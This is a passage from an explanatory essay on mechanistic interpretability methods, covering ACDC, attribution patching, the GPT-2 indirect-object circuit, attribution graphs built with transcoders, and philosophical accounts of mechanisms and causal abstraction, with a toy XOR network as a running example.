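We can run this search on the XOR network. The prompt is (1, 1), which gives y = 0, and the altered prompt is (0, 1), which gives h1 = 1 and h2 = 0. The network outputs a number instead of a distribution, so we use the distance from the original y as the metric and set τ to 0.5.

| Arrow tested | New y | Distance from 0 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| h2 → y | 2 | 2 | Keep |
| h1 → y | −1 | 1 | Keep |
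| x2 → h2 | 0 | 0 | Remove |
| x1 → h2 | 2 | 2 | Keep |
| x2 → h1 | 0 | 0 | Remove |
| x1 → h1 | −1 | 1 | Keep |

The resulting circuit has four arrows, none from x2. It reproduces the network's output on both prompts, but it computes NOT x1 (y = 1 − x1) instead of XOR. The search removed the arrows from x2 because x2 is 1 in both prompts, so the replacement value was the same as the real one. If we add a second altered prompt, (1, 0), and average the distances, a slightly lower threshold keeps all six arrows.

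A circuit therefore describes what produces the difference between two sets of prompts. The search does not detect anything the two sets have in common, however much the network relies on it.

ACDC's best-known result concerns prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small continues with a number above 17. The algorithm kept 68 of the 32,000 arrows in the model's graph. Earlier researchers had already found all 68 by hand, and these arrows covered all five types of component in their circuit.

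Other results depended heavily on the settings. Conmy and colleagues tested two tiny transformers compiled from known programs, so the correct circuits were known. ACDC did poorly on both when it replaced activations with those from altered inputs, but recovered the circuits perfectly at any threshold when it replaced them with zeros. In one experiment, the order in which it tested the arrows also affected the result. Small losses can also accumulate, since each removal may add a loss of almost τ.

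Components that work against the correct answer are especially easy to miss. If the metric is task performance, removing such a component improves the score. KL divergence penalises the removal because it measures how far the circuit's output differs from the full model's, but ACDC still found these components only at very low thresholds.

### Estimating effects from gradients

Testing every arrow separately takes a great many forward passes. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass. Cirillo and colleagues give the formula:

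ΔM ≈ ∂M/∂f(x) · (f(x̃) − f(x))

Here M is the metric, f(x) is a component's activation on the original input, and f(x̃) is its activation on the other input. The gradient ∂M/∂f(x) is the rate at which M changes as the activation changes, so the formula assumes that this rate is constant between the two activations.

In the version of the XOR network with the node s = x1 + x2, the input (1, 1) gives s = 2. At that point, y falls by 1 for each unit increase in s. Extending this slope back to s = 1 correctly predicts that y rises to 1. Extending it to s = 0 predicts y = 2, but the true value is 0, because h2 stops falling when it reaches zero.

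Edge attribution patching, or EAP, scores each arrow this way and keeps the highest-scoring ones. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) points out that because such methods rank arrows independently, the ones they keep may not form a connected graph. It compared ACDC with EAP-IG, a refinement of EAP, in models with more than 160 million parameters. The comparison used circuits of the sizes that ACDC had found, which may favour ACDC. ACDC's circuits retained 79–99% of the full model's accuracy, whereas EAP-IG's retained only 2–15%.

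### The indirect-object circuit

Later researchers have most often used a circuit that predates ACDC as their test case. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) introduced the names task, in which GPT-2 small has to finish "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". The answer, "Mary", is the indirect object, and the model preferred it to "John" in 99.3% of their sentences. They found a circuit of 26 attention heads, which they divided into seven classes.

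The main path has three stages. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads detect that the name has occurred before. Induction heads do the same using previous-token heads, which record the preceding token at each position. S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) then carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it makes the name-mover heads attend less to "John". The name movers therefore attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it to the output. The other two classes are the backup heads and the negative name movers. The negative name movers lower the score of the name they attend to.

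Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output using path patching. To test whether head A directly affects head B, they replaced A's contribution to B's input with its value on a sentence with three unrelated names, then recomputed everything after B. The change could reach B through MLPs but not through other heads, so an arrow from A to B in their diagram may represent an effect that depends on an MLP.

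Removing any one MLP after the first layer left performance on the task good, but removing all of them together made the model unable to do it. Wang and colleagues left the MLPs running in all their tests of the circuit, so its 26 heads are not a complete program for the task.

The circuit helped Wang and colleagues find a weakness in GPT-2 small. Since the circuit works by detecting repeated names, they added a sentence that also repeated "Mary", the correct answer. The model then preferred "John" in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. Repeating "John" instead reduced the figure to 0.4%, so adding a sentence was not itself the cause. Wang and colleagues concede that somebody could have thought of this test without the circuit. They also found that the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "Mary" in these prompts. The circuit doesn't explain this, because none of the sentences used to find it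 repeated that name.

### Faithful, complete and minimal circuits

To run a circuit alone, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's mean output over sentences that had the same template but three unrelated names. This removes information about which name is repeated but keeps the grammar. Let F be the average logit of the correct name minus that of the other name, M the full model, and C the circuit, with a backslash meaning "without". They proposed three criteria.

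- **Faithfulness:** |F(M) − F(C)| should be small, so that the circuit performs like the model.
- **Completeness:** |F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)| should be small for every set K of nodes in the circuit, so that the circuit and the model respond alike to the same damage.
- **Minimality:** for every node v in the circuit, there should be some set K for which |F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)| is large, so that v matters at least when K is missing.

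A faithful circuit can still be incomplete. If a model has two identical circuits and either is enough to produce the answer, each one alone is perfectly faithful. But it is incomplete, because removing it from the model leaves the other circuit, which still produces the answer, while removing it from itself leaves nothing. The two circuits together are complete and minimal, because each matters when the other is missing.

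The circuit of 26 heads had F(C) = 3.10, compared with 3.56 for the full model, so it achieved 87% of the model's performance. Every head passed the minimality test, although some changed the score by only about 1% of the original logit difference.

The circuit fell short on completeness. There are too many sets K to test them all, so Wang and colleagues tried random sets, whole classes of heads, and sets that an algorithm built one head at a time to make the difference between the circuit and the model as large as possible. The first two kinds gave small differences, but the third gave differences of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the model's whole logit difference. These sets usually mixed heads from several classes and had no obvious interpretation.

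A smaller circuit had a better faithfulness score than the full circuit (0.1 compared with 0.46, where lower is better), even though it left out the backup heads and the negative name movers, which are known parts of the mechanism. The score also compares only averages, so a circuit could do much better than the model on half the sentences, much worse on the other half, and still get a perfect score.

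### Comparing circuits with chance

A faithfulness score is hard to interpret without knowing what a poor circuit would score. In 2024, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues turned similar criteria into statistical tests in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* and applied them to six published circuits. Two came from the compiled transformers that Conmy and colleagues had used. The other four were the indirect-object circuit, the circuit for years, an induction circuit and a circuit that predicts variable names in the documentation of Python functions. The last two were found in small transformers.

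Three tests describe an ideal circuit.

- In the equivalence test, the circuit should beat the full model on roughly half of the prompts, here between 40% and 60%.
- In the independence test, the rest of the model, run without the circuit, should have scores that are statistically independent of the full model's.
- In the minimality test, removing any arrow from the circuit should matter more than removing an irrelevant one. To obtain arrows that were probably irrelevant, Shi and colleagues added random paths to the circuit and removed arrows from those.

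The two compiled circuits behaved as expected. Of the four circuits found in trained models, the induction circuit passed the independence and minimality tests, the Python circuit passed only the minimality test, and the other two failed all three tests. Therefore, none of these four circuits was equivalent to its model.

The equivalence test counts how often the circuit outperforms the model and ignores by how much, so a circuit that is always very slightly worse than the model fails. Passing means only that the test found no evidence against the circuit. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a real difference.

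They also found that the indirect-object circuit and the circuit for years were more faithful than most random circuits containing 90% of the model's arrows. Removing a random 10% of the arrows will almost certainly remove some that the task needs, so this result is less surprising than it sounds, but it does show that the published circuits are far from arbitrary.

The published circuits were also larger than necessary. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the arrows from the indirect-object circuit, and about half from the circuit for years, with little effect on faithfulness. This weakens the benchmark that Conmy and colleagues used for ACDC, which measured how well an algorithm recovered the published circuits. An algorithm that correctly left out an unnecessary arrow would have scored lower. Conmy and colleagues warned that the published circuits probably contained unnecessary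 arrows and lacked some important ones.

### Learned features as nodes

Heads and MLPs are large components that do many unrelated things, and single neurons are often polysemantic. Many researchers therefore use features learned by a sparse autoencoder. Cirillo and colleagues give its equations for an activation x:

f = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂f + b₂

The list f has more entries than x, and each entry is a feature. Training adjusts the weights to minimise ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁. The first term makes the reconstruction x̂ accurate, and the second, a constant λ times the sum of the feature values, keeps most features at zero. Researchers hope that each feature will then represent one recognisable thing. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) revisits the indirect-object task with sparse features, partly because the results can be compared with earlier findings about heads.

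A sparse autoencoder describes an activation but not the calculation that produced it. A transcoder learns to predict an MLP's output from its input, so it can stand in for the MLP. *Circuit Tracing*, a 2025 Anthropic paper by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, uses a cross-layer transcoder. Each of the transcoder's features reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. One feature can therefore replace a series of features that only keep the same information strong from layer to layer. In a prompt about capital cities, this shortened the average path from input to output from 3.7 arrows to 2.3.

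Researchers who build a graph from features still have to choose its nodes. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "during", and found no feature that was active on all twelve. Each feature that promotes "during" is active only in some contexts, and larger transcoders split such features more finely. For their diagrams, Ameisen and colleagues grouped similar features by hand into "supernodes".

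### Building an attribution graph

An attribution graph covers one prompt and one output token. Ameisen and colleagues build it in six steps.

1. Replace the model's MLPs with the transcoder. The result is the replacement model.
2. Run the original model on the prompt, and at each layer and position add back whatever the transcoder gets wrong. These corrections are constants, and appear in the graph as error nodes.
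3. Fix the attention weights, and the numbers by which normalisation divides, at their values in the original run. The result is the local replacement model.
4. Calculate the weight of the arrow from each active feature, error node or input token to each later active feature and output.
5. Prune the graph to the nodes and arrows with the most influence on the output.
6. Change some of the features in the original model and check whether the effects agree with the graph.

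After step 3, nothing between one feature's output and the next feature's input is non-linear. The weight of an arrow between two features is simply

A(s → t) = a(s) · w(s → t)

where a(s) is the activation of the source feature and w(s → t) adds up all the linear routes from s to t, through the residual stream and the fixed attention weights. The arrows into a feature add up to its input before its own non-linear function applies.

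The XOR network has no attention, so we can draw its attribution graph by hand, using h1 and h2 as the features. On the input (1, 1), every arrow from an input to a hidden unit has weight 1. The arrow from h1 to y has weight 2 and the arrow from h2 to y has weight −2, so y = 0. On (0, 1), x1 and h2 are zero, so the graph contains only x2 → h1 → y, with a weight of 1 on each arrow. The output is 1 partly because h2 is off, but the graph doesn't show h2. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest comparing prompts to find the missing features.

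Now suppose that the transcoder has learned h1 but not h2. On (1, 1), it predicts y = 2, so the error node adds −2 and the local replacement model gives the correct output, 0. If we then set x1 to 0, h1 falls to 1 but the error node stays at −2, so the model gives y = −1, while the real network gives y = 1. The model gets even the direction of the effect wrong because the error node contains a calculation that depends on x1, but the graph has no arrow from x1 to the error node.

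For pruning, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every arrow and scale the arrows into each node so that they add up to 1. If A is the resulting matrix, then

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

gives the influence of every node on every other along paths of all lengths. With the default settings, pruning removes about nine in ten nodes and all but one in 500 arrows. It also keeps some nodes that have no overall effect, because absolute values can't cancel. If a single switch controls both inputs of the XOR network, it has the maximum influence on y by this measure (ignoring the bias), yet changing it leaves y at 0.

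### How closely the replacement matches the model

Ameisen and colleagues report most of their measurements for an 18-layer research model, whose largest transcoder had 10 million features. The replacement model from step 1 chose the same next token as the original on 50% of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues included only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, which made the test harder than one on ordinary text. The transcoder had an average reconstruction error of about 11.5%, with 88 features active per token. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a transcoder with 30 million features had an error of 21.7%, with 235 features active per token.

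The local replacement model always matches the original model's output, so one has to test it by changing something. Ameisen and colleagues switched off features one by one on 20 prompts. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. This comparison used only the sizes of the influence and the effect, so it doesn't show that the graph correctly predicted whether one feature would raise or lower another.

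They also made the same changes to the local replacement model and the original, with attention fixed in both. One layer later, the effects in the two models pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction). But the errors grew over further layers, and the effects diverged more in size than in direction. The graphs are therefore much more reliable for the next few layers than for the whole route to the output.

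For individual prompts, the usual check is to reverse the sign of a group of features in the original model. For example, given the prompt "calc: 36+59=", Claude 3.5 Haiku used one set of features for the last digit and another for the approximate size of the sum. Reversing the features for the 6 in 36 changed the answer from 95 to 98, which ends in 8, as 9 + 9 does. Reversing the features for the 9 in 59 gave 91, although the same reasoning would suggest 92.

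These checks are weaker than they appear. Ameisen and colleagues say that direct arrows between features are "nearly forced to be confirmed" when attention is held fixed, because the experiment repeats the calculation that produced the arrow's weight. The experiment is more informative about whether the effect continues along later arrows. The researchers also usually tried several ranges of layers and used the one with the largest effect.

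Because the attention weights are fixed, the graph shows what information moved between positions but not why. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph has arrows from the earlier "Sally" to this output, but it doesn't show that the model attended to the earlier "Sally" because it also followed "Aunt". Ameisen and colleagues found many cases where this made the graph essentially useless. Error nodes caused a similar failure when a request for malware contained scrambled spelling. Almost all the nodes for the scrambled words were error nodes, so nobody could trace the source of the model's refusal.

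The companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), applies the method to a range of behaviours in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Anthropic has also released *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library for making the graphs. According to its PyPI page, the library can compute an attribution graph and set features to chosen values, so a user can test the arrows in the graph.

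### Arrows that hold for every prompt

One can also describe the connection between two features independently of the prompt. The part of an arrow's weight that runs only through the residual stream equals the source feature's activation times a constant V, which Ameisen and colleagues call a virtual weight. V depends only on the transcoder's weights, so it is the same for every input.

However, millions of features share the residual stream, so almost every pair has some virtual weight, including pairs that are never active together. To filter these out, Ameisen and colleagues multiply V by a measure of how often two features are active together:

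E[aᵢaⱼ] / E[aⱼ] · Vᵢⱼ

where E is the average over a dataset, i is the source and j the target. More of the strongest connections then made sense. But the new weight combines a causal quantity with a statistical one, and it depends on the dataset again. It also handles inhibition badly. If one feature always prevents another from becoming active, the two are never active together, and the formula gives their connection a weight of zero.

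### What a missing arrow means

In a causal graph, a missing arrow from A to B means that A has no direct effect on B. A missing arrow in a graph extracted from a neural network means less, since A may still affect B directly.

| Graph | What an arrow means | Where it holds | What removal does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect-object circuit | One head affects another, or the output, without passing through a third head | On average over sentences from 15 templates | Intervenes on the network: the tests set whole heads to their means and never cut single arrows |
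| ACDC circuit | Replacing what the arrow carries makes the metric worse by at least τ, given earlier removals | On average over the chosen pairs of prompts | Intervenes on the network: the receiver gets a value from the altered prompt |
| Attribution graph | The source adds this amount to the target's input in the local replacement model | On one prompt, with attention fixed | Edits the description: pruning changes no activation |
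| Virtual weights | The source would add this amount per unit of activation through the residual stream | On every prompt, though the two features may never be active together | Edits the description |

A circuit is a causal graph of the network only while an intervention holds everything outside the circuit at chosen values. The four-arrow circuit from the XOR network correctly predicts the effect of x1 as long as x2 stays at 1. If it were a graph of the whole network, x2 would have no effect on y, but changing x2 from 1 to 0 on the input (1, 1) changes y from 0 to 1.

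Replacing part of a network can also disturb it more than replacing all of it. In the XOR network, copying in h2 alone moved y further than copying in both hidden units. Shi and colleagues found that overwriting the indirect-object circuit or the circuit for years did more damage than overwriting the entire model. The effect disappeared when they used zeros as replacement values, so they concluded that damage from removal isn't enough to judge a circuit.

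Completeness is the criterion that comes closest to testing whether a circuit is also a causal graph of the intact network. It treats removing any set K of the circuit's components as an intervention, and requires the circuit without K to predict what the model does without K. Wang and colleagues searched for sets where this prediction fails and found errors of up to 3.09, even though the full circuit matches the intact model to within 0.46.

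## What a mechanism contains beyond a graph

Even if a circuit correctly predicted the effect of every possible removal, its diagram would show only which components affect which others, but not what each component calculates from its inputs. Those calculations are a large part of what researchers want from a mechanism.

The output of the XOR network is y = h1 − 2·h2. If we change the weight on h2 from −2 to −1, the nodes and arrows stay the same, but the output on (1, 1) becomes 1 instead of 0. The network now computes OR, which is 1 when at least one input is 1. If we also allow a bias, so that y = b + w1·h1 + w2·h2, the same graph fits four logical functions.

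| b | w1 | w2 | y when zero, one or two inputs are 1 | Function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −2 | 0, 1, 0 | XOR |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 0, 1, 1 | OR |
| 1 | −1 | 2 | 1, 0, 1 | XNOR (the inputs are equal) |
| 1 | −1 | 1 | 1, 0, 0 | NOR (neither input is 1) |

Marking each arrow as positive or negative would not distinguish XOR from OR, since in both networks h1 raises the output and h2 lowers it. An attribution graph includes the size of each contribution, but the sizes distinguish the two networks only on some inputs. On (1, 1), the arrow from h2 to y has weight −2 in the XOR network and −1 in the OR network. On (0, 1), h2 is inactive, and the two attribution graphs are identical.

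### Three things called a mechanism

For causal modellers, a mechanism is the function that sets the value of one variable. The XOR and OR networks have the same mechanisms for h1 and h2 but different mechanisms for y.

Philosophers of science use "mechanism" to mean more than a graph. *Thinking about Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) defines mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes". In one of its examples, a neuron releases molecules that diffuse across a gap and bind to receptors on the next neuron, changing that neuron's electrical charge. The molecules and receptors are entities, and diffusing and binding are activities. In a diagram of A → B → C, the arrows stand for activities, and the explanation is incomplete if nobody can specify one of them. By this standard, a list of the arrows that a search algorithm kept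 is only part of a mechanism, because it doesn't specify the activities.

The philosopher James Woodward's definition of a mechanism, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015), is closer to causal modelling. Each part must follow a rule that still holds under interventions, and it must be possible to change one part's rule without changing the others. Together, the rules must show how the output would vary if somebody changed the parts or their inputs. The XOR network meets these conditions, with its three formulas as the rules. Woodward also defines direct causes by intervention (Millière and Buckner, *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, 2024), so they match the arrows of a causal graph.

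The philosophers hold that a mechanism is always a mechanism for some phenomenon. A worm has a mechanism for backing away from a touch, but there is no mechanism of the worm as a whole. GPT-2 likewise has mechanisms for particular behaviours, and which of its heads belong to a mechanism depends on the behaviour.

Many interpretability researchers want to extract an algorithm from a network. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, define mechanistic interpretability as the study of a network's inner computations and their translation into "human-understandable algorithms". Researchers already have a complete list of functions for any network whose internals they can inspect, but that list would not be enough to give them such an algorithm.

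| Who uses the word | What a mechanism is | Example from the XOR network |
|---|---|---|
| Causal modellers | The function for one variable | y = h1 − 2·h2 |
| Philosophers of science | Organised parts whose activities produce a phenomenon | Two hidden units that add up the inputs, and an output unit that combines their results |
| Interpretability researchers | An algorithm that people can understand | Count the inputs that are 1, and answer 1 if the count is 1 |

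An algorithm also specifies what the numbers represent. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a vehicle, the part of the network that carries information, from its content, what the information is about. The unit h2 is a vehicle, and "both inputs are 1" is its content. Researchers use the word "feature" for both, which makes it easy to confuse what a network represents with where it does so.

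The three uses overlap in practice. *From Observation to Insight* (2026) defines a mechanism as a pair (V, f), where V is a set of entities and f is the function by which they change, combining the causal modellers' use with the philosophers'. Usage is looser still in interpretability. In *Mechanistic?* (2024), Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four uses of "mechanistic". The narrowest technical use requires a causal claim, a broader one covers any study of a model's internals, and the other two refer to a research community and to the whole field.

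*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) proposes a stricter definition, under which an explanation must be falsifiable, refer to real entities inside the model, and be causal-mechanistic. A companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), describes a causal-mechanistic explanation as one that gives a continuous, step-by-step causal chain rather than a correlation or a general law.

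### One set of weights, many nodes

Suppose we apply the XOR network to each pair of neighbouring bits in a row of five. It then marks where the bits change, so 0, 0, 1, 1, 0 gives 0, 1, 0, 1. The graph has 17 nodes and 24 arrows because it contains four copies of the network, but the program needs only the original nine parameters, which it uses four times.

Another program could give each copy its own nine parameters, 36 in total, with the same values. The two programs would have the same graph and the same functions, and every intervention on an activation would have the same result in both. But changing the output weight from −2 to −1 turns all four copies into OR if they share it, and only one copy if they don't. Training also affects the programs differently, since correcting an error at one pair changes the calculation at every pair when the weights are shared.

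A transformer uses the same weights at every token position. In a causal graph of activations with a separate node for each position, one attention head becomes ten nodes on a ten-token prompt, and the graph doesn't show that they belong to the same head. The philosophers' diagrams allow for such repetition. Craver, Glennan and Povich (2021), in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, note that one component can appear at several stages of a process, as the heart does in the circulation of the blood.

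Shared weights also complicate Woodward's condition that one can change each part's rule separately. Software can overwrite a head's output at one position and leave the others alone, but editing the head's weights changes its rule at every position. If the parts are the ten nodes, whether they meet the condition depends on which kind of change one allows. If the whole head counts as one part, this problem doesn't arise, because editing its weights changes only that part's rule.

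### Connections whose strength depends on the input

With only two positions to attend to, an attention head's output is

o = a·v1 + (1 − a)·v2

where v1 and v2 are the values and a is the attention weight on the first. Suppose a is 0.9 on one prompt and 0.1 on another. Raising v1 by 1 then raises the output by 0.9 on the first prompt and by 0.1 on the second, although the arrow from v1 to o is the same in both.

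The attention weight is an activation, so a also has an arrow to o. The graph would be the same if the formula were o = a + v1 + v2, where v1 has the same effect whatever the value of a. The arrows show that a and v1 both affect o, but not that a controls how much v1 affects o.

The attention weights alone don't solve the problem. If v1 and v2 are both 5, the output is 5 for every value of the attention weight a. Millière and Buckner likewise warn that pictures of attention patterns are not enough to establish how information flows through a model.

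Connections between ordinary units can also depend on the input. In the XOR network, for example, the effect of x1 on h2 depends on x2. Attribution graphs avoid this dependence only by fixing the attention weights for a single prompt.

### Parts are not causes of their wholes

A layer consists of its neurons, so a causal graph with separate nodes for both can be misleading. Let H be the pair (h1, h2). Arrows from h1 and h2 to H would be wrong here, even though their values determine H. In a causal graph, we can set a node without changing its parents, but we can't set H to (0, 0) while h1 remains 2, because h1 is the first entry of H. The arrows would be correct only if the program copied h1 and h2 to another place in memory and calculated y from the copy.

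Philosophers call the relation between a mechanism and its working parts constitution, and distinguish it from causation. Craver and colleagues follow the philosopher David Lewis, who held that a cause and its effect must be distinct events that do not overlap. Saying a whole sentence, for instance, does not cause you to say its first half. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that a part and its whole change at the same time and depend on each other, whereas a cause normally comes before its effect and does not depend on it.

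Not every part of a system is a working part of a given mechanism. In a 2007 book on neuroscience, Carl Craver proposed a test called mutual manipulability. The activity of a component X is part of the mechanism for a system's behaviour if:

1. X is a part of the system;
2. some intervention on X's activity changes the system's behaviour;
3. some intervention on the system's behaviour changes X's activity.

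The standard example is a roundworm that backs away when something touches its head. One of its sensory neurons passes the test because it fires when researchers touch the worm, and the worm no longer reverses if they disable the neuron.

### The objection to mutual manipulability

Craver required the interventions to be ideal, meaning that an intervention on one variable may affect another only through the first. Baumgartner and Casini (2025) argue in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation* that the third condition can never meet this requirement. A worm can't behave differently unless some of its parts do, so whatever changes the behaviour must also change some of the parts. It can't change them through the behaviour unless wholes cause changes in their own parts, which Craver denies. Likewise, in the XOR network, we can't change H first and wait for h1 or h2 to respond.

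Craver and colleagues reply that the experiments never really intervene on a whole. To touch a worm is to intervene on the input of a process, and to watch it reverse is to observe the output. They replace the old test with three experiments:

1. Supply the input while preventing the component's activity, and check that the output changes or fails to occur.
2. Stimulate the component, and check that the output occurs.
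3. Supply the input normally, and check that the component becomes active when the output occurs.

The component's activity must also be of the same kind, and within overlapping ranges, in all three. Touching a worm makes the sensory neuron fire faster. Extreme artificial stimulation can make the neuron fire fast enough to kill it, but touch never does. Without this requirement, one might conclude that the neuron's firing belongs to a mechanism by which touch kills neurons. A component that meets all these requirements lies causally between the input and the output, which is what Craver and colleagues mean by a working part.

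We can apply the experiments to h2 and the behaviour of answering 0 when both inputs are 1. The input (1, 1) sets h2 to 1, and keeping h2 at 0 changes the output from 0 to 2, so h2 passes the first and third experiments. For the second, we set h2 to 1 on the input (0, 1). The output becomes −1 instead of 0, so h2 fails if the output must be exactly 0. In Jurafsky and Martin's version of the network, the final ReLU turns −1 into 0, so h2 passes.

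h2 detects the same condition in both versions, so it would be odd to call it a working part in only one. Craver and colleagues don't have to draw this conclusion, because they offer the experiments only as a sufficient test. Their example is a person's two kidneys, either of which can regulate the concentration of blood plasma on its own. Removing one kidney has no effect, for the same reason that removing name-mover heads does little damage when backup heads compensate.

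The matching requirement would rule out some unrealistic interventions on networks, such as setting h2 to 50. But it compares the values of one component at a time, so it would allow the combination h1 = 2 and h2 = 0, which no input produces.

Baumgartner and Casini object that a test that gives only a sufficient condition for being a working part can never show that something is not one. They also argue that if the phenomenon is the relation between input and output, the new experiments don't manipulate it. Tapping a worm changes the input, while changing the relation would require something like rewiring its brain. Similarly, choosing the input (1, 1) in the XOR network leaves the relation unchanged, but changing the output weight from −2 to −1 alters it. In their view, only ordinary causation remains. *Rethinking interlevel experiments* (Şerban 2026) also concludes that the new account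 reduces constitution to causal mediation, in which one variable affects another through a third.

That reduction matters less for neural networks than for the philosophy of neuroscience, because patching experiments already test for causal mediation and researchers can read from the program which neurons make up a layer. The lack of a test for showing that a component is not part of a mechanism is more serious. Researchers who publish a circuit of 26 heads need grounds for leaving out the other 118, and a head's failure in one of these experiments is not enough to exclude it.

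### When a system carries out a computation

Even if we know all the parts and functions of a network, we may still want to know what makes it true that the network carries out one algorithm rather than another. Philosophers have long asked this about brains. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) traces an early answer to Hilary Putnam, who proposed in 1967 that a system implements a computation if some mapping pairs the system's states with the computation's states so that changes in the system follow the computation's steps.

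Putnam and John Searle later argued that such a condition is far too easy to meet. The recurrent XOR network, for example, outputs 1, 1 and 0 when given the bits 1, 0 and 1. A rock warming in the sun passes through three temperatures in three minutes. If we map the first two temperatures to 1 and the third to 0, the rock goes through the same sequence as the network. If any mapping were allowed, almost any physical system would implement almost any computation.

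David Chalmers responded that a computation has several components at each step, and that a physical system implements it only if the system has corresponding parts with matching causal relations. The rock fails this test because nothing in it corresponds to the input bits. If the second bit had been 1, the network's later outputs would have changed, but the rock's temperatures would not have.

Geiger, Harding and Icard make the matching of causal relations precise. They assume that explaining a computation is a kind of causal explanation, though they acknowledge that some philosophers deny this. Such an explanation identifies what makes a difference to an outcome, and therefore what would have happened if things had been different. They write the algorithm as a causal model. A system implements the algorithm if every intervention on the algorithm has a counterpart on the system with matching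 effects, perhaps after the system's variables are redescribed and grouped together. The algorithm is then a causal abstraction of the system.

Their main example is a task in which a person or animal sees two pairs of objects and judges whether both pairs show the same relation. They do if both pairs contain identical shapes or both contain different shapes. One algorithm compares the objects within each pair, then checks whether the two answers agree.

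Another system might have two internal variables, D1 and D2. D1 compares the first pair of objects, but nothing uses its result. D2 works out the final answer directly from all four objects, and the output copies D2. Overwriting D1 has no effect on the output, so an ordinary patching experiment would find no sign that the system uses a comparison of the first pair.

Yet the system implements the algorithm under a suitable redescription. D1 gives the result of the first comparison, and the second result is whether D1 and D2 agree. To imitate setting the algorithm's first comparison to "same", we set D1 to "same" and replace the function for D2 with one that compares only the second pair. The output then changes exactly as it would in the algorithm.

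Many people would say that we have rewritten the system to make it fit the algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that it seems wrong to explain the system's success by this algorithm, but they still count the system as implementing it, because the mapping gives complete control over the system in the algorithm's terms. They hold this view despite a recent theorem that, if redescriptions are unrestricted, almost any network implements any algorithm that has the same inputs and outputs and fits inside it.

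Ayonrinde and Jaburi require explanations to refer to real entities inside the model, which would be a reason to reject such cases. Geiger, Harding and Icard concede that no set of internal states in the second system simply stands for the first comparison, and that one has to identify that comparison through the operations that imitate changing it. If only stored values or directions in activation space count as real entities, the algorithm doesn't describe this system's mechanism.

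### What else the mapping might need

Some philosophers hold that a computation's states must represent something, and that this takes more than having a causal role. Geiger, Harding and Icard list three conditions for a part of a system to represent a property during a task. The part must carry information about the property, the system must use that information, and the part must be able to misrepresent the property.

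It is hard to tell from causal structure alone whether a network has made an error. The network with output weights (1, −1) computes OR perfectly, but it also computes XOR with one mistake, on the input (1, 1). If we choose the description that matches exactly, we choose OR, and the network has made no mistake. To call its answer on (1, 1) an error, we need a reason to prefer XOR, the less accurate description. Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest there may be one if a larger system treats the answer as an error and tends to correct it, or if the simpler algorithm makes better predictions.

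| Position | What the mapping must do |
|---|---|
| Putnam's early view | Pair the computation's steps with changes in the system |
| Chalmers | Pair components with parts, and preserve the causal relations among them |
| Geiger, Harding and Icard on implementation | Match the effects of every intervention on the algorithm, after any redescription of the system's variables |
| Geiger, Harding and Icard on good explanation | Also help to predict behaviour on new inputs and after further learning |
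| Views that require representation | Also connect the computation to states that represent something |

A mechanism has to predict behaviour because researchers can observe so little of it. Any mapping that gave control would be enough for controlling one fixed network on a fixed list of inputs, but we usually want to know what the network will do on untested inputs. For example, a child who uses the algorithm above to compare pairs of shapes and faces should also be able to compare arrows pointing up or down, as long as the child can tell the two directions apart. If the child fails, the variable that seemed to represent sameness represented it only for shapes and faces.

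A contrived mapping gives no reason to expect such success, because it may have been fitted to the inputs already tested, and nothing ensures that new inputs will produce the right values of its variables. Williams and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the philosophy of biology. Biologists describe the same organism at several levels without treating one as uniquely correct. Williams and colleagues would judge a division of a network by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention, and they expect the best division to depend on the purpose of the research.

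There is some evidence that restricted mappings help with prediction. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite a 2025 study by Huang and colleagues that used only linear redescriptions of activations. In that study, knowing where a language model encoded an algorithm's variables helped predict how the model would behave on altered versions of a task. For example, a model that can judge whether a price lies between two numbers might be given the price in Turkish lira instead. Roughly speaking, the models answered correctly when they matched the new input to the variables of the algorithm they already used.

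## Matching a network to a simpler causal model

We can summarise the XOR network without mentioning its weights. It computes whether at least one input is 1 (OR) and whether both are (AND), and outputs true when OR is true and AND is false. This summary is a causal model because we can set its variables. For example, on the input (1, 1), setting AND to false changes the output from false to true. The summary is a causal abstraction of the network if it also correctly predicts what happens when we make the corresponding changes inside the network.

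### The definition

The definition that Geiger, Harding and Icard use has five parts:

1. A detailed model L, here the XOR network.
2. A simpler model H, here the inputs, OR, AND and the answer "OR and not AND".
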